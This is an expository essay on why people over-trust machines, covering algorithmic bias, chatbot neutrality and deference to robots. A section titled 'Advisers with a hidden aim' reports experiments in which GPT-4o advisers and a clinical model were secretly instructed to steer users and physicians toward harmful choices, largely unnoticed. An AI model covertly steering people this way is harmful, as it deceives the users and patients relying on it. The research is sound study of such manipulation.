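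People hold unfavourable as well as favourable beliefs about machines, and the same behaviour can support either. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, studied content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from websites. They distinguish a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative one, the belief that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgements. Which one a person applied depended partly on traits related to trust. If a moderation program removes every post containing a certain slur, one user may consider it impartial, while another who quoted the slur to complain about it may think the program can't take context into account.

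### Less outrage when a program discriminates

Amazon once developed a program that rated job applicants from one to five stars and marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based an experiment on this case in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Participants read about discrimination against women by either a human recruiter or an algorithm.

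In eight studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. Bigman and colleagues attribute this to people being less inclined to see an algorithm as motivated by prejudice. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm, rather than their employees, reduced inequality. The difference in outrage also held among more than 150 technology workers in Norway, even those who said they knew more about AI. Outrage at an algorithm's discrimination rose when participants learned that its programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices, which gave them people they could suspect of prejudice.

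It is partly reasonable to judge a prejudiced recruiter more harshly than a hiring program that makes the same unfair decision, because motive matters in judging a person and the recruiter may mistreat women in other ways. Motive matters much less in judging the company, which chose the program, decided how thoroughly to test it and kept it in use. The rejected applicant loses the same job either way, and a company that runs one program in every office can repeat the unfair decision far more often than a single recruiter could.

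Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, found that people were less likely to see racial or gender disparities as biased when an algorithm produced them. People thought an algorithm applies its rules regardless of who is being judged, and inferred that it treats everyone equally. But a rule can be applied consistently and still be unfair, as the lender's rule about recent moves shows. Members of the groups that stood to lose made the same inference. This inference also made people less willing to act against possible discrimination, so a disparity that would prompt complaints about a manager may go unchallenged when software produces it.

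The reduced blame is not universal. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that they held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by staff. Respondents may expect more of a government than of a company. The Netherlands had also recently had a scandal in which the tax authority, partly using a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. People who remember such a case have a counterexample to the machine heuristic.

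Even these respondents assigned the public body less responsibility when an outside firm had developed the algorithm than when the body had built it itself. An agency could reduce the blame it faces by buying its software, even though it would still have chosen the software and acted on the results.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

People who assume that a chatbot has no motive may not ask whose purposes it serves. Sabour, Liu and colleagues studied this risk in *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. Their 233 participants each considered three hypothetical decisions. The decisions were either financial (choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or an online clothing platform) or emotional (handling low self-esteem, a fight with a close friend or criticism at work).

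Each decision had four options. The researchers designed one to best meet the needs described and made the other three worse in recognisable ways. The bad purchases were a product that did not exist, one that exceeded the buyer's needs and budget, and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. The bad ways of coping were avoidance, venting without reflection and self-blame.

Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three advisers, all built on GPT-4o, now an old model. The first had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden aim, which its instructions defined as a score of 100 points if the user ended up favouring a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and 0 for the best one. The third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation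 tactics. All three advisers also had the participant's personality profile.

The hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring the bad option by roughly five to eight. The share of people who preferred it grew by a smaller factor. If 10% would have done so anyway, the odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by five gives 5 to 9, or 36%. Preferences shifted by as much as 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. The manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the shift, so the hidden aim was enough to cause it without them.

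Most participants still called the adviser helpful. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) gives these percentages:

| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial decisions** | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| **Emotional decisions** | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |

A satisfaction survey would therefore be little help in finding out whether an adviser has a hidden aim. Suppose half of all financial advisers had a hidden aim but used no special tactics. Learning that a user found one adviser helpful would lower the chance that it had a hidden aim from 50% to 47%. For emotional advice, the chance would hardly change.

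The scenarios were hypothetical, and the products had no brands or history, so participants had few preferences of their own to defend. In the emotional scenarios, the researchers decided which option was best, but someone may sincerely find it helpful to talk about a quarrel, whatever the advice. Some participants mentioned unprompted that the adviser might have an ulterior motive. All the advisers were machines, so the experiment can't show that people followed them because they were machines.

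In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) compared a chatbot with human advisers. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

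This looks like the machine heuristic, but the chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants were told that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice. If people had followed the chatbot because they thought nobody stood to gain, the disclosure should have weakened its effect. They may have believed that a machine sticks to the facts even when its owner has something to sell. A simpler explanation is that a chatbot quickly produces plausible arguments and answers every objection, which people find persuasive whether or not they think it is neutral.

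*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model with hidden instructions led physicians to make harmful decisions even in their own field. The 225 physicians, from 42 countries, worked on anonymised neurocritical care cases. Each used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed on which options were correct and which were harmful. The rate of harmful decisions rose from 2% under the first set to 49% under the second, and the rate of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%.

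With the hostile version, 190 of the physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of them reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians reported suspecting deliberate steering. The experiment didn't measure how often medical software has hostile instructions, which is presumably very rare, but it shows that a doctor's approval is weak evidence that the software has none. This kind of influence doesn't require a bad option or a malicious aim, since the analysts studied by Herdagdelen and colleagues mostly adopted preferences that a coin flip had given their agent.

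### Politics without a plot

A system can also favour some people even if nobody hid an aim in it. The political theorist Langdon Winner made this argument about technology in general in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His best-known example is the low bridges over the parkways to Long Island's beaches. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses in order to keep out poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that the rules already barred buses from the parkways, so the bridges may prove little about Moses's intentions.

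Winner's example of the tomato harvester is better because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picks tomatoes in a single pass. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. The machine worked the same way in every field, and Winner saw no plot against small farmers or pickers.

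The university could have spent its research money on tools for small farms, so funding the harvester instead was a value judgement, even if nobody discussed it as one. A critic can object that calling the harvester political is uninformative because every useful invention has losers. That objection somewhat weakens Winner's broader claims, but it doesn't address the university's choice of what to fund.

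Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied a similar idea to software in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a system biased if it discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. An occasional error isn't bias under this definition, and neither is a lender's refusal of people who won't repay. Because the discrimination must be unfair, nobody can identify bias from statistics alone.

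Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguish three sources of bias. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designers, as when a company trains a hiring program on the past choices of managers who preferred men. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. In the airline reservation systems that American travel agents used in the 1980s, a screen had room for only a few flights, and agents mostly booked from the first screen. The sorting rule placed journeys on a single airline ahead of those that combined two, which disadvantaged foreign airlines without domestic American routes.

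Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, because the users or their circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind. A mammography program might work equally well for every group in the country where its makers tested it, then miss more cancers in a country where women have denser breast tissue. Inspectors would not find this fault before release unless they knew where the program would be used. Better training data would help with a pre-existing bias, and a different display would help with the airline screens, but an emergent bias requires checks that continue after release.

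### Health costs in place of health needs

American hospitals and insurers use prediction programs to find patients with complex needs, who then get extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used program that made accurate predictions. They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital.

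The program did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

This happened because Black patients had worse access to care and received less of it, so they cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Of two equally ill patients, one might see specialists regularly and cost $10,000 a year, while the other can't easily get to appointments and costs $8,200. The program correctly predicts a higher cost for the first patient, so the hospital offers extra help to the one who already gets more care.

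Obermeyer and colleagues found that the program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so it would have passed an audit that compared its forecasts with actual spending. The bias appears only when the forecasts are compared with patients' health. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had had equal priority, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, instead of 17.7%.

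Choosing cost made some sense, because insurers hold complete spending records, while measures of health are patchier, and one purpose of these schemes is to avoid expensive emergencies. But when the program's makers chose what it should predict, they decided whom the scheme was for, before they wrote any code. Users rarely see this kind of designer's assumption, because a doctor who looks at a risk score has no reason to think that it measures spending.

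The researchers then worked with the program's maker on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This version reduced the bias by 84%, as measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same scores.

### Where programs can be fairer than people

That repair is also the best argument for using programs. A hospital could not have reduced its doctors' bias by 84% by changing what they predict, and would have had trouble even measuring it. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare scores with records for nearly 50,000 patients because the same procedure produced every score.

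Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that discrimination can be easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person. A manager accused of discrimination can give a respectable reason for each decision, and may sincerely believe it. With a program, an investigator can change an applicant's sex, run it again and see whether the score changes. Investigators can also check which outcome the developers told it to predict. These checks require access to the program, its training data and its stated objective. Subpostmasters had no such access to the Post Office's Horizon software, so the law has to guarantee access before anyone can benefit from these checks.

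Programs may also discriminate less than people. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied how New York City judges decided whom to release before trial. They trained an algorithm to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. In their simulation, the algorithm could cut such failures by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more failures. These gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

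These figures come from a simulation, since no judge acted on the algorithm's advice. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have turned up, so the researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones, who see similar defendants. Judges may legitimately care about things the algorithm ignored, such as whether a defendant would lose a job. Still, the researchers compared the algorithm with what judges actually did, which is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to use it.

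Programs also force a choice between tests of fairness, which judges can avoid stating. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that several reasonable tests can't all hold at once unless prediction is perfect or the groups have the same underlying rates. Suppose a program labels defendants in groups A and B as high or low risk. In both groups, 70% of defendants labeled high risk and 20% of those labeled low risk miss their court date, so the labels mean the same thing for everyone. But if half of group A and 30% of group B miss court overall, then 36% of the group A defendants who do attend were labeled high risk, compared with about 9% in group B.

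| Per 100 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk, missed court** | 42 | 14 |
| **High risk, came to court** | 18 | 6 |
| **Low risk, missed court** | 8 | 16 |
| **Low risk, came to court** | 32 | 64 |

Of the 50 people in group A who came to court, 18 had a high-risk label, or 36%. In group B, 6 of 70 had one, or about 9%. A defendant who comes to court is therefore about four times as likely to have a high-risk label in group A as in group B. The developers could set a different threshold for each group to equalise these rates, but a high-risk label would then mean something different in each group.

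No program can be free of systematic error by every measure, so somebody has to decide which errors matter most. Judges face the same conflict between measures whenever the groups before them differ, but they don't have to say how they resolve it, and an observer would need thousands of their decisions to find out.

### Politically neutral chatbots

In July 2025, US President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, including about uncertainty, and that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put these requirements into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures.

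The order applies to what agencies buy, so it doesn't directly regulate the chatbots that the public uses, although developers may not want to maintain two versions. It forbids developers to encode partisan judgements intentionally, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Because this rule is mostly about motive and disclosure, it has little bearing on an unintended slant that a model picked up from its training data. Critics pointed out that the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. A model whose answers reflected this view would satisfy the administration but look partisan to many other people.

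In October 2025, OpenAI described its own test for political bias, which used about 500 questions on 100 topics, some worded neutrally and others with a strong liberal or conservative slant. A model graded the answers for faults such as stating political opinions as the chatbot's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's responses in actual use showed any sign of political bias.

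Anthropic's test, published a month later, used 1,350 pairs of requests in which the same task came from opposite political sides. One pair might ask for essays in favour of each party's health policy. A grading model checked whether both requests got equally good help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Developers have since replaced all these models. Each company designed its own test and used its own model as the grader.

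Paired requests test whether a model treats mirrored inputs the same way. This standard works well for essays about tax policy but poorly for questions with a known answer, because a model that defended a true claim and a false one equally strongly would get a perfect score. The order's requirements for truth and neutrality can therefore conflict. Which one applies depends on whether a question counts as settled, and the two sides often disagree about that.

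In 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. The raters, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Prompting a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, so developers have some control over it. But perceived slant is an awkward target because people tend to see answers that match their own views as balanced.

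*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* explores where this can lead, using a mathematical model of an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how its advice makes the user feel. Such an AI tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect the tilt can discount it, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who don't expect it treat the AI's agreement as information about the facts. Such a chatbot could seem fair to everyone while moving their beliefs about the facts further apart. This result is theoretical and doesn't establish how strongly real chatbots behave this way.

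Small slants in a machine's output matter because people don't notice them. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Biased autocomplete suggestions shifted the writers' opinions toward the bias without their noticing. Warning them about the bias beforehand did not prevent the shift, and telling them afterwards did not undo it.

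Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers can only approximate neutrality. Every answer leaves out some facts, and refusing to discuss an issue can help one side. They propose eight partial techniques, including refusing, presenting several reasonable views, disclosing a model's slant, and keeping a variety of models available so that no single slant dominates. Each has drawbacks. For example, refusal makes a chatbot useless to someone who wants to understand a ballot measure, and a variety of models does little for a person who uses only one.

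It is impossible for a chatbot's answers to favour nobody by every standard, but chatbots are not all equally slanted. A model that writes a good essay for one party and refuses to write one for the other is worse than a model that helps both, and paired tests can detect this without a complete theory of neutrality.

### What a defensible claim looks like

Any rule that sorts people depends on somebody's view of which mistakes matter. People who believe machines are neutral mistakenly infer that a machine's decisions are neutral because the machine has no prejudice of its own. Software does lack prejudice, and most programs apply the same rule to everybody, but that rule may still be unfair to a renter, a patient or a voter.

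An organisation can defend a narrower claim if it compares the program with what it would replace. For instance, the results of Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues support the claim that their algorithm could have jailed fewer New Yorkers than the judges did, with smaller racial disparities and no more missed court dates. The claim specifies the task, the measure of error, the groups and the alternative, so someone who thinks the measure is wrong knows what to dispute. The maker of the health program can likewise say that its revised version is much less biased against Black patients than the old one, without calling it neutral.

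Such a claim needs new evidence when circumstances change. If New York changed its bail law or started texting reminders to defendants, different people would miss court, and the old comparison would no longer show that the algorithm was fairer than the judges.

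## Treating the machine as a partner

Someone who doesn't believe a machine is neutral may still defer to it out of something like politeness or team spirit. Colleagues often accept each other's suggestions to avoid an argument or return a favour. People seem to do some of this with computers too, though most would deny it because they know a program has no feelings to hurt.

### Computers as social actors

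In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University proposed that people automatically apply social rules to computers, a hypothesis known as "computers are social actors" (CASA). Heyselaar (2023) explains the evolutionary reasoning behind it in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. For nearly all of human history, anything that praised people or answered them was alive, and usually human. Brains developed fast responses to such cues and have not had time to develop different ones for machines. A few lines of text on a screen may be enough to trigger those early responses.

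Nass's participants seemed unaware that they were responding socially to computers, unlike a driver who knowingly pleads with a car on a cold morning. However, the hypothesis is not that people believe computers are human.

To test the idea, the Stanford researchers took findings about how people treat each other and checked whether they still held when a computer replaced one of the people. *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995) used minimal cues to give computers a dominant or submissive manner, and reported that people reacted as they would to similar human personalities. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different one, and also found signs that people retaliated.

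Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether users simply had the programmer in mind. They told some people that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently to the same interaction, which counts against that explanation. But people don't treat computers exactly like people either. In Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation*, participants held a text conversation with a program, and those who thought they were talking to a person put far more effort into the relationship.

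### A shared grade

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 students to rank 12 items, including water, a flashlight and vodka, by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged views on every item with a computer and ranked the items again. The computer's ranking was derived from the student's by a fixed rule (it put the student's second item fifth, for example), so everyone faced the same amount of disagreement. The computer's comments were also the same for everyone.

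The researchers told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count. Separately, they told half that they were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the rest that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer".

The shared evaluation affected everything the researchers measured. Students who expected it felt more like part of a team and saw themselves as more cooperative and more open to the computer's influence. They rated its information as better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The reported statistics imply a large effect on the rankings, about 0.9 standard deviations. The team label had no detectable effect on anything, although *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a later review, attributes this kind of result to the team colour. Judging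 employees and software on their joint results may therefore change much more than calling the software a teammate.

The paper says the effects were the same as in a team with another person, but no student worked with a person, so the comparison rests on earlier research. The scales for cooperation and openness to influence also shared two questions, so their results are not independent. A student who expects to share a grade has a practical reason to coordinate, or may infer that the experimenters trust the computer. Incentives could explain the change in rankings without loyalty, but they don't so easily explain why students thought identical information was friendlier.

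### The politeness effect that disappeared

People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. In 1994, Nass and colleagues reported the same effect with computers. A computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test and displayed praise for its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room.

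Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands in 2022, following the original scripts. Higher figures mean more favourable ratings:

| | Rated on the same computer | Rated on a different computer |
|---|---|---|
| **1994, 20 people** | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| **2022, 132 people** | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The new experiment was big enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, about a third of the original effect. The result is strong evidence against the hypothesis in its original form, which was that everyone responds this way regardless of their experience with computers.

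Heyselaar tested only politeness towards a desktop computer, so her study doesn't show that people have stopped applying social rules to machines altogether. She also points out that people now assume computers are connected, so participants may have been polite on both machines. The average ratings fit that suggestion, since they hardly changed between the two experiments for the same computer but rose for the other one. But averages from two countries, 28 years apart, are weak evidence of why people gave those ratings.

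Age may also matter. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults under 30 no longer show the effect but older adults do, especially those aged 43 to 51. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the hypothesis will hold for chatbots because they are newer than desktop computers and give much richer social cues. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised version of the theory, which proposes that experienced users develop separate habits for dealing with machines. If so, someone may thank a chatbot out of habit and still reject its advice.

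### Following a robot that has just erred

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues, describes an experiment on whether people would follow an unreliable robot during a staged fire. Forty-two volunteers, mostly students, followed a machine marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it. With some volunteers it entered the wrong room and circled twice, and with several it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in by.

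Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and only three left by the marked exit. The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had led them astray. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, 2018) gives slightly different totals: 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood beside it, as did all 13 who had not. Some volunteers followed the robot even when it pointed them to a dark room blocked by furniture.

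Most participants had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. Wagner suggests that some saw no connection between poor navigation and emergency guidance, while others thought the smoke was part of the experiment and felt in no danger. Many did not notice the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. Following the robot was also more reasonable than it sounds, because the smoke was in the hallway they had entered through, and an emergency robot might well have information about a safer way out.

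The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure. However, they didn't test a human guide or a plain illuminated arrow in its place, so the experiment can't show whether people treated the robot as a partner, an official or a moving sign.

### Random advice on whether to fire

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people a simulated drone and a robot that introduced itself as fallible. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile, and they never learned whether they had been right.

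In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3% of such cases. Participants almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed. These percentages are shares of decisions, although a university press release, reprinted as Murray's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI*, says that two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds.

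The robot's advice made participants less accurate. In the first experiment, their initial answers were right 72% of the time, but accuracy fell to 54% when the robot disagreed. Because it disagreed half the time, accuracy over all trials fell by about nine percentage points.

Participants would have found it difficult to tell that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have done so. A perfect robot would have disagreed whenever the participant was wrong, or about three times in 12 trials, while the random one disagreed about six times. Someone who thought they were guessing would have expected six disagreements however good the robot was. Participants were unsure of their answers and rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Changing their answers made sense given that belief, but they had little evidence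 for the belief.

The second experiment also compared a human-like robot with a box-shaped machine that showed its advice as text. People changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with the human-like robot and 65.1% of those with the box-shaped machine. The researchers found a significant effect of human-likeness using a statistical model, but in a simple comparison, with roughly 850 disagreements per machine, a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

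### Do simulations exaggerate deference?

The evacuation research suggests that people are more cautious about following a robot on a screen than in the smoke, even though nobody can get hurt in a simulation. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people had to escape from a virtual maze, and the share who said they trusted the robot fell by 53% after it guided them badly. In a later virtual evacuation, described in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, 75% of people followed a robot that led them towards an exit. That fell to 60% if the robot had made a mistake earlier, 45% if a crowd was running the other way, and under 12% if both were true.

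*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger may make people more willing to follow a robot and hand it responsibility. But the volunteers in the smoke knew they were in a study. They may have assumed that the university wouldn't harm them, and so deferred to the experimenters rather than the robot.

A better test uses people who don't know they are taking part. Wagner describes one in which a robot asked passers-by to let it into a locked student dormitory. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals about 80% of the time when it posed as a food delivery robot. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in. So people do comply outside the laboratory, though holding a door open is a much smaller request than firing a missile.

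The strike experiment may exaggerate deference for a different reason. Its participants had only a brief memory to weigh against the robot's advice, while a trained crew would have its own evidence and procedures. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military target identification, so their percentages can't be used to predict what drone crews would do.

### Language models and robots as colleagues

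In a field experiment, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) randomly paired 2,310 people with another person or an AI agent to produce advertisements for a think tank. People paired with an agent produced about 60% more per worker and sent 23% fewer social messages. Their advertisements had better text and worse images, and did about as well overall when the researchers ran them online. The drop in social messages may mean that people didn't treat the agent quite like a colleague, though it may also reflect what the agents wrote to them.

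In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, who developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without a language model. Individuals with the model did about as well as pairs without it. Both experiments show that a model can do some of a teammate's work, but neither tested the same model presented as a teammate and as a tool, so they can't show whether the partner role itself makes people accept more bad advice.

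In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying a lasting working relationship. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command simulation with either a robot adviser or a human one. They then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. Their adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and later recommended the opposite.

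After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. Nearly all of these 30 changed again after the second recommendation. Some cadets wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, but the group advised by a robot changed their answers about as much as the group advised by a human. At each stage, cadets said they were just following the adviser in no more than 8% of the written explanations.

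The social-actor hypothesis predicts this result, but other explanations fit too. No cadets received the same advice from a stranger or reconsidered without any advice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of three months together from the effect of reading an argument. One cadet called the recommendation a "request", which suggests that some may have taken it as an instruction for the exercise.

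### Human-like and machine-like voices

If people defer to machines partly for social reasons, a warm human voice should sway them more than a flat synthetic one. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues tested this in *What's the Difference?* (2026) with 81 people who read descriptions of symptoms and chose among three diagnoses. A supposed AI symptom checker then agreed or disagreed in one of two voices. The human-like voice had audible breaths and hesitations, and the machine-like one was slow, low and flat.

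Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI disagreed and 1.2% when it agreed. The voice made no significant difference, although people found the human-like one warmer and more trustworthy. The estimates make a large effect on confidence unlikely, but they do not rule out a sizeable effect on how often people changed their diagnosis. Participants found both voices fairly artificial, and a more convincing one might have a larger effect.

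Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite a survey of earlier research, which found that people generally prefer human-like voices but that evidence on whether such voices persuade them is inconsistent. A company that measures only how much customers like and trust its assistant could therefore easily overestimate how much the voice affects their decisions.

### Loyalty, objectivity and the next mistake

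A person who sees a machine as a partner may accept its advice out of loyalty or politeness, while someone who sees it as a neutral instrument may accept the same advice because the machine heuristic leads them to presume the machine is objective. A hospital that gives its diagnostic program a friendly name and advertises it as free of human bias may encourage both responses.

Loyalty to a machine probably influences people most when they share a result with it, as in the desert task, while belief in its objectivity probably matters most when the question seems to have a factual answer. In the strike experiments, people who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to change their answers. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that belief in the robot's competence mattered, even if some participants also wanted to go along with it.

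The two views should also lead to different reactions after a mistake. People forgive a colleague's slip but think a calculator is broken if it gets one sum wrong. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing mistakes reduced confidence in a statistical model more than in a person, which fits the second reaction. Social cues may soften that reaction. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that reacted to its own error with human-like emotion seemed more trustworthy than a neutral version that had made no error. The retaliation in Fogg and Nass's experiment suggests that loyalty can also turn into resentment.

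Either reaction can be wrong. Suppose a new machine has an 80% chance of being a good one that is right 95% of the time, and a 20% chance of being a poor one that is right 60% of the time. Its user, working alone, is right 65% of the time. If the machine's first answer is wrong, the chance that it is a good one falls to one in three, and its expected accuracy falls from 88% to 72%. That is still better than the user's own accuracy, so the user should keep following it. If the second answer is wrong too, its expected accuracy falls to 62% and the user should stop. A user who sees the machine as a broken instrument may give up too early, after the first mistake, while one who is loyal to it as a partner may keep following it after the second.

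### Teammate or tool

Designers disagree about whether to encourage the partner view. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues argue that automation should help people coordinate joint work. Each party has to be predictable, share enough knowledge with the others and accept redirection when priorities change. For example, an autopilot that silently compensates for ice on a wing until it reaches its limit leaves the crew with a sudden emergency. A better team player would show the crew early that it was compensating more than usual. Klein and colleagues did not think any foreseeable machine could take on the full commitments of a human teammate.

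The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers should present computers as powerful tools under human control. He thinks the teammate metaphor leads designers to imitate people and neglect what computers do better, such as searching huge databases and displaying a lot of information at once. He also thinks it blurs responsibility, which only people and organisations can bear. On this view, a navigation app that shows several routes and lets the driver choose is a good model, and it needs no personality. In medicine, Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a similar argument for making systems deliberately machine-like so that patients don't confuse them with doctors.

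The two sides disagree less than they appear to from their slogans. Both want systems that people can predict and direct, and an autopilot can warn of ice without having a name or calling itself "I". Much of the remaining dispute is about social presentation, and there is little evidence that presentation changes decisions. The team label had no effect in the 1996 study, the human-like robot made a difference of about three percentage points, and the voices made no detectable difference. Shneiderman's concern about responsibility doesn't depend on these results, because a friendly interface could confuse people about who is accountable even if it never changed their answers.

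An experiment could separate the two questions by giving people four equally accurate versions of the same system. Two would be presented as a teammate and two as a tool, and one of each pair would add coordination features, such as showing what the system will do next. Over several weeks of real work, the researchers would record how often people followed right and wrong advice and how they reacted to a planted error. If the teammate presentation made people accept more wrong advice without helping them use right advice, that would support Shneiderman. If the coordination features improved joint results under either presentation, Klein and colleagues would be right about what automation needs, and designers could provide it without presenting the system as a teammate.

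The experiment would need about 4,500 independent responses to wrong advice under each presentation to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between the two strike robots. If an experiment that large found no difference, designers could choose the presentation on other grounds, such as which one makes it clearer who is responsible.

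## How the biases change joint decisions

A patient needs a radiologist and a program to be accurate together, whether the radiologist follows the program out of loyalty or because it seems objective. To judge a human-machine team, researchers therefore have to work out how accurate it could have been if the person had used the machine's output perfectly.

### The best a team could do

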